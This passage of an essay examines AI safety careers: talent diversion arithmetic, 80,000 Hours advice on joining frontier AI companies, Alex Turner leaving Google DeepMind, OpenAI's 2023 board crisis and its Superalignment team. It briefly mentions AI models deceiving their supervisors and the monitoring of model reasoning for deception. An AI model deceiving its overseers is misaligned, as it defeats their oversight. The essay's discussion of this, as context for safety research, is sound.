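| 10,000 | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 1.8% |

The middle column of percentages overstates the accelerationists' case because it counts policy analysts, few of whom can train a language model. The 36% figure overstates it further. It would be right only if the average safety researcher were three times as good as the 5,000 people in the first row, who are supposed to be the best in the world.

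If the capabilities workforce is 10,000 and the 600 technical safety workers are about as able as everyone else, their joining it would increase capabilities work by 6%. The gain is real but small for an industry growing this fast. A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the capabilities workforce grows by 30% to 40% a year. At that rate, companies would hire another 600 people in about two months anyway.

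A 6% larger workforce would also speed up AI development by less than 6%, because researchers share a limited supply of chips. If speed rises with the square root of the number of researchers, 6% more people make progress 3% faster, and a ten-year project finishes about three and a half months early. Under the assumptions most favourable to speed, where AI ends all deaths and only people now alive count, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points. The required cut is about 0.2 points for a delay of three and a half months, and about one point in the table's most extreme case.

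So the 600 safety researchers would together have to reduce the chance of human extinction by about 0.2 percentage points to justify staying where they are. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks safety research does some good will find that easy to believe, but someone who puts it at 0.1% can't, because the required reduction is larger than the entire risk. If half of the 600 would otherwise have gone into finance or physics, both the delay and the required reduction roughly halve.

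The accelerationists' best argument is about a few extraordinary people, and averages may miss it. If one researcher in a thousand has the idea that everyone else spends the next five years developing, it matters a great deal where that person works. The safety movement has had such people, most obviously Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. But his safety research did more for AI products than most capabilities research has, so he is a weak example of talent lost to AI development.

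### The opposite complaint

Some critics accuse the safety movement of doing far too much to advance AI development. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay in the magazine Palladium, Landau-Taylor (2025) argued that the movement inspired, funded and staffed the companies it now fears. He wrote that telling ambitious people that superintelligence is possible and would be immensely powerful made some of them want to build it.

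Much of Landau-Taylor's case is a history of connections made through the AI safety movement. Peter Thiel, a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, met a founder of DeepMind at one of its events and became the company's first investor. Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to the rationalists, also invested early. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and months later they helped found OpenAI. Landau-Taylor says that from 2015 to 2022, leaders of effective altruism openly supported a recruiting pipeline into the AI companies and invited the companies' heads to speak and recruit at the movement's conferences.

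This was foreseeable. Landau-Taylor recalls asking two leading rationalists in 2013 whether their campaign to publicise the danger of AI might speed up AI research. Both agreed that it might, and neither had an argument that the benefits would outweigh the harm.

The usual reply, which has some force, is that someone else would have built these companies. A founder who met an investor at one conference might have met a different investor elsewhere, and people outside the movement made, or could have made, the key inventions. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* notes that a university lab could in theory have taken the next step to GPT, since training a language model then needed only a handful of chips. Kidd similarly thinks others would soon have discovered reinforcement learning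 from human feedback.

But that reply works only if the movement made almost no difference to timing. Keeping 600 technical researchers out of capabilities work for ten years delays AI by about three and a half months, by the arithmetic above. If the movement's early money, ideas and recruits brought the present boom forward by even six months, the movement has sped up AI on balance. Six months seems a modest effect for a movement that helped bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Landau-Taylor doesn't say how many of the companies' researchers came through the movement. A number would help, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

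Kidd's other defence is that faster progress also helped safety researchers. They could not study how one model argues against another, or how to supervise a model that might be deceiving them, until models were capable enough. Kidd doubts that delaying ChatGPT by a year or two would have produced much extra safety research, because so few people were in the field. He even says that "all safety work is capabilities work", since people use a technology more once they can steer it. These arguments are a good reason not to regret all of the acceleration. The quoted claim is also surprising from the head of the largest safety fellowship, and it leaves accelerationists with less to complain about.

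Landau-Taylor's advice for the future is weaker than his account of the past. He argues that buying time is pointless because American institutions are getting worse, so the government would be less competent if superintelligence arrived later. He thinks improving institutions is a better use of a career. But many safety advocates want the time for technical research, which he grants the danger justifies, and research accumulates even while governments decline. He also saw no reason in January 2025 to expect superintelligence soon, a view that has become much harder to defend.

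If safety advocates persuade the US government that AI will determine the future, he expects it to fund military research, as it has with other powerful technologies. The same engineers would then work on the same systems for a different employer.

### Who the training route leaves out

Whether the AI safety movement draws people away from AI development or into it, most of them are researchers. In *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, Clay (2025) found broad agreement among leaders of safety organisations that the movement's greatest shortage of people is outside research. Yet almost every entry programme trains researchers. In a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, respondents named leadership, policy expertise and media work as more neglected than research. Clay had completed a selective fellowship for school-age students, then spent six months unsuccessfully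 applying for others.

Clay thinks the imbalance sustains itself. Someone who has completed a research fellowship can easily show an employer that they care about AI safety, so they have an advantage even when the job is running an office or talking to journalists. Young people notice this and aim for research. The movement ends up choosing its managers and advocates from people it selected for other talents.

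The numbers from MATS fit this account. Of the 126 offers for summer 2026, 107 went to people who had applied for experimental research and only 17 to people who had applied for policy and strategy (applicants could choose more than one). Kidd replies that other fellowships already specialise in policy, and that the committee of experts who help choose mentors has tended to rate policy proposals lower. He also says there is no shortage of people for support roles, and wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that MATS hires about 2% of applicants for operations jobs, which is lower than its acceptance rate for fellows. Both claims could be right, since a movement can have hundreds of applicants for a finance job and nobody who can run an organisation of fifty people. MATS began to respond in autumn 2026 by adding a track for people who want to start organisations.

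The other common complaint is that the people on this route all know one another. Transformer describes a field whose researchers, many of them in Berkeley, San Francisco and London, often share funders, offices, friends and partners, and publish on their own forums before or instead of submitting to journals. Some told the AI professor David Krueger that they didn't publish in academic venues because everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, calls the field an "epistemic community", in which career advice, forums, forecasting and prize competitions recruit people and shape what they regard as knowledge.

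Insularity has the advantage of speed, since researchers who trust each other can share a result in a day, while even a fast conference takes about three months. But it also means that fewer outsiders check the work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. The study was a pilot with one person doing all the coding, and it had no comparison group of ordinary AI papers, which might have done no better.

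Contacts also affect who gets in. MATS says applicants need no experience in AI safety, but its own analysis found that a reference from someone at a safety organisation improved an applicant's chances more than any other kind of reference. Such a reference only weakly predicted how well the person would later perform.

A safety movement that recruits through friends at elite universities and AI companies will compete with those companies for the same few people. One way to divert less talent is to recruit elsewhere. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) tested whether IT consulting firms, which employ some three million people, could supply engineers for safety work. Moving a good engineer from a bank's software project to testing AI models takes no one away from AI development.

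### When AI does some of the research

All of these calculations count people, but AI now does some of the research. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that anyone who wants to succeed in AI safety now has to use AI all the time at work, and that some companies let candidates use AI assistants in coding interviews.

This could make talent diversion more or less important, depending on whether AI multiplies people's output or adds its own. If AI tools double everyone's output, 600 safety workers would still add 6% to a capabilities workforce of 10,000. If AI systems instead do the work of another 10,000 researchers, the 600 would add only 3%. If AI does the work of 90,000, they would add 0.6%, and the supply of chips would matter far more than people's career choices.

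Access to AI tools also depends on who pays to run them. MATS gives technical fellows a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month. In January, when the budget was $12,000 for the whole programme, Kidd said that most fellows spent much less, so a lack of computing was not holding many of them back. That could change if research comes to depend on running large numbers of AI agents. Fellows might then get more done at a frontier AI company just because they had more computing there, so they would give up more by choosing safety.

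Junior researchers are likely to be affected first, because supervisors can give AI agents the short, well-defined coding tasks they used to give trainees. Kidd expects AI to reduce the technical skill a newcomer needs and to make good research managers the scarcest people in the field within a year or two. If that is right, neither camp loses much when an average graduate joins the other, and they will compete for the smaller number of people who can tell which experiments are worth running and whether an AI's answer is correct.

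Safety researchers also plan to use automation. Kidd says much of the field's money and effort now goes towards what Jan Leike of Anthropic calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI just capable enough to speed up safety research more than it speeds up capabilities research. With such a system, a few hundred people could direct work that would once have needed thousands, and the movement would have less reason to recruit from AI companies. However, capabilities researchers could use the same system, and they have far more chips to run it on.

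## The dispute over taking jobs at AI companies

Safety researchers who want access to the newest models and the most chips usually have to join a frontier AI company, and safety advocates have argued for years about whether they should. Many have taken advice from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that developed alongside effective altruism and runs a job board listing posts at these companies. The charity has become more cautious about these jobs since 2023 but still recommends some of them.

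### From encouragement to "it's complicated"

The charity 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. Its *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, published in June 2023, called leading AI companies an important career option and said that many of their roles could do a lot to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

The 80,000 Hours job board included jobs well outside safety research. In early 2024 Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, complained that it advertised jobs such as prompt engineer and IT support as "handpicked" to help solve the world's most pressing problems. 80,000 Hours had removed one listing that Ellen flagged, because the job looked more like capabilities work than it had in the original advertisement. But Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 2023 guide, replied that a job at one of these companies could be the best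 step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles".

This became harder to defend a few months later, when a series of safety researchers left OpenAI. Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that the company had been too manipulative and reckless for 80,000 Hours to keep advertising its jobs. The charity had also lost confidence in OpenAI. It kept listing the company's jobs, but only those in information security and direct safety work.

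In August 2024 the charity reissued its guide as *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* Koehler (2024) explained that the events of the past year had made its staff more concerned about the companies. The new verdict was "it's complicated". Benjamin Todd, the charity's founder, used the same words in May 2026 in *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution.

The guide recommends technical safety research, some work on AI governance, jobs designing and running a company's safety policies, and information security. It advises against most other jobs, including building stronger models, sales, fundraising and personnel, unless applicants trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping them. 80,000 Hours guesses that information security work protecting a powerful model from theft is useful even at an irresponsible company, but that handling the company's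 communications isn't.

Most of the warnings are about what happens after someone accepts a job. Pay that rises with each year of service makes it hard to leave, and colleagues who believe in the company can slowly change a newcomer's mind. Some companies have also suggested other roles to people who applied for safety jobs. 80,000 Hours tells readers to keep friends and savings outside the company and to be ready to quit. Todd also suggests that readers write down in advance what would make them reconsider, and give the list to a friend who will hold them to it.

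The guide treats fine-tuning, and other work done after a model's main training, as less likely to speed up AI than building larger models. This guidance is now out of date, because since August 2024 companies have made some of their biggest gains by using reinforcement learning at this later stage. An engineer who followed the guide today could avoid building larger models and still end up doing capabilities work.

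80,000 Hours made AI its main focus in 2025. Its announcement, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), gave three reasons: AGI might plausibly arrive within a decade, few people were working on the risks, and governments had not yet settled the rules. The charity planned to do little or no further research on careers unrelated to AI. The announcement originally referred to "AGI by 2030", but the charity changed this in January 2026 because it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

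As of 2026, 80,000 Hours' policy is to endorse the roles on its job board, not the organisations offering them. Its staff usually spend less than a minute on a vacancy when they know the employer and the type of job. They warn that working somewhere harmful may corrupt a person's values or signal support for the harm. In August 2026, effective altruism's *Opportunities Board* still advertised an OpenAI job researching the dangers of AI that improves itself. That board gets most of its listings from 80,000 Hours and another careers charity.

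Critics want the warnings beside the advertisements because people can apply without opening the guide. Ellen asked for a link in each listing. One critic, commenting on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, the announcement of the charity's YouTube channel, asked for a separate category for high-risk jobs. The critic also argued that the advice had given ethically motivated people permission to choose companies over universities, leaving universities with fewer people to act as independent critics and advise governments.

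The charity discloses a conflict of interest in a footnote. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

### Reasons to join

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Coefficient Giving for Anthropic, to help write the document setting out how its model Claude should behave. He defended the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, while putting the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He also wrote that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that in a wiser world none would be allowed to try.

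Carlsmith took the job because he thinks a frontier AI company can do useful things that outsiders can't. It can study dangerous behaviour in the strongest models, publish what it finds, and set practices that rivals copy. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a policy Anthropic published in 2023 that tied stronger models to stricter safeguards, after which OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar policies within about a year. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm but is less sure of this than he would like. He also thinks an employee can do good at a company that does harm, so his decision doesn't depend entirely on his opinion of Anthropic.

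Access to the newest models matters more for some kinds of research than others. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, pointed out that bad behaviour such as deception can appear suddenly from one generation of models to the next, so people studying it benefit from seeing new models early. Researchers studying how models work internally can still learn plenty from models that anyone can download. Todd added that a safety idea achieves little until somebody builds it into the product, which is easier for an employee to do.

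Some advocates would join even a reckless company. Researchers associated with Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, have argued that about ten concerned people inside one could accomplish a lot, because the first few safety measures require the fewest resources and are the most useful. Todd takes this seriously but doubts that many people could do it. He said that people who disagree with their company's mission tend to quit within a couple of years.

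Others want to gain skills at AI companies and move to safety work later. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours reasoned that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2021, so one more person in capabilities work adds only 1/6,000 to the total. But a tiny share of a huge harm can still be large. If those 6,000 people together raised the risk of human extinction by five percentage points, each one's share would be about 1 in 120,000, equivalent to about 67,000 expected deaths among people now alive. Many conference authors also don't work on the strongest models, so a new hire at a frontier company would probably account for more than 1/6,000. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people could use it to justify almost any harmful job, but doesn't rule it out.

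In the boldest version of the argument, a commenter replying to Ellen said that safety-minded people should take even capabilities jobs. The commenter reasoned that somebody will fill the post, so it may as well be somebody who worries about the risks. Managers can easily dismiss a safety researcher who talks about catastrophe, since that is the researcher's job, but a worried engineer is harder to ignore.

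### Reasons to stay out

Safety research can speed up the technology it is meant to make safe, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. Ellen thinks this usually happens, because engineers can build better products with tools for inspecting and steering models, and research on a dangerous ability can give colleagues the idea of developing it. 80,000 Hours guesses that much of this research still reduces risk on balance. Todd defends the research by arguing that a world racing ahead without it looks worse.

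Suppose each extra year before AGI would let safety researchers cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A technique that brings AGI forward by three months then raises the risk by a quarter of a point, and is worth having only if it cuts the risk by more than that. Nobody knows either number for any real technique, so people rely on their general view of whether alignment research works. Todd thinks much of the disagreement over these jobs comes from differences in that view. People who expect catastrophe and think alignment is hopeless want a pause instead.

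Speeding up AI progress might not always be bad. If software progress slowed while the world's stock of chips kept growing, later advances could come more suddenly, leaving less time to adapt. 80,000 Hours mentions this possibility, but Ellen objects that AI companies contribute to the growth in chips. They buy chips faster than Nvidia can supply them, and their orders lead manufacturers to expand.

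Respected safety researchers also lend the company their reputation. Ellen calls this "safety-washing" and says it helps companies recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers. Another commenter worried that job listings on 80,000 Hours have the same effect on a larger scale, because readers associate the charity with doing good. Carlsmith tried to limit the effect by publishing thousands of words about his disagreements with Anthropic and his worries about it before he started there, which few new employees do.

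Working at an AI company changes even a well-meaning employee's incentives. Employees who own shares profit from the company's commercial success, and managers can move a safety researcher onto product work. Carlsmith negotiated the right to publish without Anthropic's approval on anything except his work there, but most recruits have less bargaining power. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post arguing against these jobs, warns that a researcher who makes an important discovery may be bound by an agreement not to take it elsewhere.

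Anyone who makes one AI company more successful may intensify the race by pushing its rivals to hurry, although rivals also compete for the same chips and staff, so one company's gain can slow another. A reader of Carlsmith's essay said it "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and suggested that he campaign for an international treaty instead. Another reader replied that Carlsmith had weighed the arguments differently. That seems right, and someone who accepts much the same arguments could still reasonably refuse the job.

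### If someone else would take the job

Applicants often tell themselves that if they turn a job down, someone else will take it. A hypothetical example with numbers shows when this is a good reason to accept.

In a hypothetical case, an AI company is hiring a safety researcher, and its top applicant is 10% better at everything than the runner-up. The runner-up would remove 50 points of risk through research, where a point is some small, fixed chance of catastrophe, and add 40 by improving the company's products and speeding up AI. The top applicant would remove 55 and add 44. By accepting, the applicant would remove 5 more points than the runner-up and add 4 more, reducing risk by 1 point overall. If the research sped up AI more, so that the runner-up added 60 points, the applicant would add 66, and accepting would increase risk by 1 point.

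In general, if the runner-up would remove *S* points and add *H*, and the applicant is better at all of it by a fraction *e*, accepting removes

*e* × (*S* − *H*)

points on balance. A small edge makes the effect small, but it can't turn a harmful job into a good one. If the job does more harm than good, doing it better makes things worse.

The argument for putting careful people in capabilities jobs depends on the applicant doing something that the runner-up would not. Suppose the runner-up would add 100 points of harm and remove none. The applicant works 3% faster and adds 103, but also removes 5 by raising concerns and persuading colleagues. Taking the job then reduces harm by 2 points. If the applicant works 6% faster, it increases harm by 1 point. On this argument, the best recruit is a conscientious engineer who isn't especially good at the job. Ellen, who would rather see "less talented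 sketchy-looking people" join the companies, agrees about talent but not about conscientiousness.

These figures are based on the company always filling the post. The last column of the table instead uses a 20% chance that the post would otherwise stay empty, which cuts the runner-up's expected effect by a fifth.

| Job and applicant | Runner-up removes / adds | Applicant removes / adds | Net points removed if the post is always filled | Net points removed if it might stay empty |
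|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research that speeds up AI a little | 50 / 40 | 55 / 44 | 1 | 3 |
| Safety research that speeds up AI a lot | 50 / 60 | 55 / 66 | −1 | −3 |
| Capabilities work, careful and 3% faster | 0 / 100 | 5 / 103 | 2 | −18 |
| Capabilities work, careful and 6% faster | 0 / 100 | 5 / 106 | −1 | −21 |

For the careful engineer who works 3% faster, taking the job becomes harmful once the chance that it would otherwise go unfilled exceeds 2%. 80,000 Hours thinks the companies' high salaries and fast hiring suggest a shortage of talent, which makes the last column more realistic than the one before it. The case for taking a capabilities job to keep out somebody worse is therefore very fragile.

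The table also leaves out what the applicant and the runner-up would each do without the job. If the applicant could remove a net 4 points at a nonprofit, none of these four jobs would be worth taking. And if the runner-up for the capabilities job went to a rival company, the careful engineer would not have kept that person out of the industry by taking it.

### Alex Turner at Google DeepMind

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, spent the first months of 2026 trying to influence the company from inside. In February the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop contract terms against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and allow "all lawful use" of its models. Anthropic refused. Google was negotiating its own deal with the Pentagon, and Turner wanted it to refuse too.

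In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) writes that he thought Google would hardly notice if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen to one or two people it couldn't replace. He therefore concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a 2018 pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic after Turner contacted him about it.

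Turner also used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal. It would have banned AI from choosing targets without human control and set up a seven-seat body to review contracts. The company could overrule this body, but would have to tell its AI staff in a yearly report that it had done so. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, told Turner to have two senior policy people evaluate it. By Turner's account, they never gave him an assessment. More than 600 employees signed another letter asking Google to turn down classified work. In late April, news broke that Google had signed.

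Turner says the contract's ethical terms aren't binding. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar conditions. Turner resigned without another job and knew of only one other person who left over the deal.

His efforts may have had some effect. The New York Times reported that the court brief made some Pentagon officials more hesitant about relying on Google. But the final deal contained none of the binding limits he wanted, even though signers of the 2018 pledge held some of the most senior jobs in the company. Turner concludes that society can't rely on ethical people with "a seat at the table".

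This was an unusually hard test, because the government was threatening to punish a company that refused. Turner's work gave him no authority over contracts, and his essay gives only his account. He infers from the weak terms that Dean never threatened to resign, but he won't disclose what they discussed over lunch. When Dean left Google in August, Turner welcomed this as honouring the pledge, but admitted that no public evidence connects it to the contract. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reported Dean's departure alongside those of several other prominent researchers and Hassabis's move from chief executive to chairman.

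Turner sought outside pressure by asking the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell for public statements on the dispute, but says neither made one.

Turner's account also weakens the case for doing safety research inside a company. He expects Google to rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. A classified military data centre has no connection back to the company, so Google's researchers can't do this there, and he doubts that the military has trained its own people to do it. A company can therefore sell its model to a customer that won't use the safety team's method, even if the method is good.

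### When employees did change a decision

Employee protest has clearly succeeded at Google before. In 2018 the company dropped a military contract after employees protested, adopted principles against building weapons, and then withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion contract. It removed its prohibitions on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Fortune reports that employees' power has waned since the 2018 protests, though Turner notes that Google recently stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review.

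In a more recent example, Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that OpenAI employees confronted the company's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, in May 2026 about the company's links to a political group that its president had helped to fund. Employees had also objected to OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. On 1 June the company published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, which said that employees' political donations don't represent the company. Around the same time, it withdrew its support for the liability bill and endorsed a much stronger one.

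The order of events suggests that the employees helped but doesn't prove it, since OpenAI was also facing questions from reporters. Changing sides on the bill was a bigger concession than the statement, which required little of OpenAI and left out Lehane's role in setting up the political group.

Neither concession at OpenAI was nearly as damaging to business as defying the Pentagon. Carlsmith, too, is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would seriously damage its business. Employees seem most likely to win when giving in would do their company little harm, but the decisions that matter most for catastrophic risk may be those where it would do serious harm.

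80,000 Hours presents the OpenAI episode as evidence that staff have influence. Its *What should you do next?* tells employees of frontier companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It gives two other examples from OpenAI: Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the widely read forecast *AI 2027*. Both did this after leaving OpenAI, so they are better examples of the value of experience at a company than of influence within it.

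### Should people criticise each other's jobs?

In March 2023 an effective altruist overheard someone at a party jokingly accuse a friend of selling out by working at a large AI safety organisation. Eevee (2023), in *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, asked people to stop making such accusations. Eevee argued that outsiders rarely know why someone took a job and that nobody knows which safety strategy will work, so people should criticise organisations, not individuals, unless the individuals ask for feedback.

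Most people who replied disagreed. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that people's standing among effective altruists should depend partly on their careers, which account for most of their impact. He could think of no career more harmful than work on cutting-edge AGI capabilities. Another commenter, levin, argued that Eevee's reasons would also protect someone who advertised cigarettes. He added that the same politeness would have discouraged people from questioning employees of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder gave heavily to effective altruist causes and turned out to be stealing from customers.

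Eevee then explained that the post was meant to protect only safety staff. Habryka still objected that a company can call almost any job "AI safety" and use the label to attract idealistic applicants. Someone else compared the conversation to a sect.

Habryka and levin had the better argument. Effective altruists tell people that choosing a career is one of their most important moral decisions, so they can hardly treat the result as a private matter. 80,000 Hours itself published a list of harmful jobs in 2015 that included weapons research and marketing for gambling. But Eevee was right that an employer's name is little guide to what a person does there. By asking politely about the job rather than joking about selling out, one commenter learned that an Anthropic developer put the chance of doom at 50%, worked on capabilities, and seemed to have given safety little thought.

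### The accelerationist's view of the same employees

Accelerationists judge these employees by whether they delay AI. Todd joked that Beff Jezos had read the first half of Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", about the losses from delay, and got bored before the second half, about extinction.

There is some evidence that safety concerns slow AI companies down. Carlsmith believes that Anthropic made sacrifices in the past to avoid pushing the frontier forward. After its employees complained, OpenAI endorsed a bill that a group backed by Andreessen's firm opposed. But critics such as Ellen argue that safety researchers speed the companies up.

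Both complaints can be correct about different jobs. Accelerationists have reason to object to an employee who persuades a company to delay a model or support stricter laws, but one who makes the model follow instructions reliably is probably helping them. An accelerationist running an AI company might sensibly hire many alignment researchers and keep them off the policy team.

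## OpenAI, 2023 to 2024: the board crisis and the loss of safety staff

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and employees got him reinstated within five days by threatening to leave. Six months later OpenAI broke up the team it had created to make superintelligent AI safe. Both camps still cite these events when they argue about who should work at AI companies, although the popular account of Altman's firing and return is mostly wrong.

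OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a business that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. The board's independent directors, who held no shares, had the formal power to dismiss anyone and were supposed to put the benefit of humanity ahead of profit.

### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed Altman. The four were chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he quit. The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave in its announcement was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and it gave no examples.

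On Sunday night the board refused to bring Altman back and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. By the end of Monday, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever signed it too. On Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

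Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to quit believable. According to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023), the employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for them all, so they could leave together and keep working for Altman. An engineer who resigns in protest usually gives up a salary and the company hires somebody else, but OpenAI could not have replaced 97% of its staff. The directors could legally choose a chief executive, but they had no way to keep the staff from leaving.

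In October 2025, Sutskever gave a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. A forum user posted it as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors weren't obviously friendly with Altman. He hadn't expected the employees "to feel strongly either way" about the removal.

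The employees had several reasons to sign. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that the company's commercial prospects would make their equity worth millions of dollars. According to Fortune (2024), hundreds of them had joined since ChatGPT's release a year earlier, often from product, sales and marketing jobs.

Safety staff also signed the letter. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in May 2026 that she signed because she feared everyone would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to a trial report on the website Sarkari Forms. A former colleague estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the long-term dangers of AGI. Only 23 employees didn't sign, so at least about seven people in that group did. The 97% who signed preferred Altman's OpenAI to a new division of Microsoft,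 but some of them may have wanted AI development to go more slowly.

### Was it a fight about AI safety?

Accelerationists believed that directors with ties to effective altruism had sacked Altman to slow AI down, and that the employees had chosen faster development. Eight hours after the dismissal, one AI entrepreneur called it "the doomer terrorist opening salvo", Dodds reported in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*. Andreessen posted "E/Acc!" and Verdon declared that nobody would trust doomers again.

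The guess was plausible, since Toner had been associated with Coefficient Giving and the board had explained almost nothing. But Altman was an odd champion of acceleration. He had toured the world warning politicians about the "existential" danger of AI, though he had also publicly shown interest in Verdon's ideas.

Most of the evidence since then suggests that the board fired Altman because it distrusted him. Toner said in a 2024 interview that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it, and that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She denied that a technical advance had frightened them. She also said that Altman tried to push her off the board after she co-published a paper that praised Anthropic's approach to safety over OpenAI's (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

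Sutskever had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, supplied most of the screenshots in it. She later testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Altman told the same jury that he was honest and trustworthy (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026).

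The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, interviewing dozens of people and reading more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI released, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their authority, but too hastily, and that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. The review deserves some suspicion because OpenAI commissioned it, but Toner, who disagrees with the company about nearly everything else in the dismissal, also says that the problem was trust.

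Safety was indirectly involved. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion of the company's safety review in connection with the GPT-4 Turbo model. If he did lie, that mattered because directors can't oversee safety using false information. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). However, Sutskever admitted that he had only Murati's word for the GPT-4 Turbo story and still didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He said the affair had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge.

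Some of what happened after the dismissal fits the accelerationists' theory better. Sutskever testified that the board talked to Anthropic that weekend about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. He remembered Toner as the director most supportive of the idea. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. He also recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Toner, he said, replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission.

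Sutskever opposed the merger and disagreed with Toner's remark. He isn't a neutral witness either, since he still has a financial interest in OpenAI and thinks it is probably paying his lawyers. But if his memory is right, at least one director would have accepted the end of OpenAI as an independent company. That isn't evidence that Toner dismissed Altman to achieve this.

### The Superalignment team

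OpenAI had launched its Superalignment team in July 2023, four months before the crisis, with Sutskever and Jan Leike in charge. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a four-year goal of working out how to make AI systems much smarter than humans do what people intend. It argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback wouldn't be enough, because people can't reliably judge the work of such systems. The team planned to build an AI researcher about as capable as a human, test it thoroughly, and then use enormous amounts of computing to have it do the rest of the alignment research.

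The announcement was also a recruiting appeal. Sutskever and Leike wanted successful machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment, and told them "this is your time to make the switch!" A frontier AI company was openly engaging in talent diversion. OpenAI also promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured so far.

The team received nothing close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power, and executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. The team still published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage of computing power held up its more ambitious ideas.

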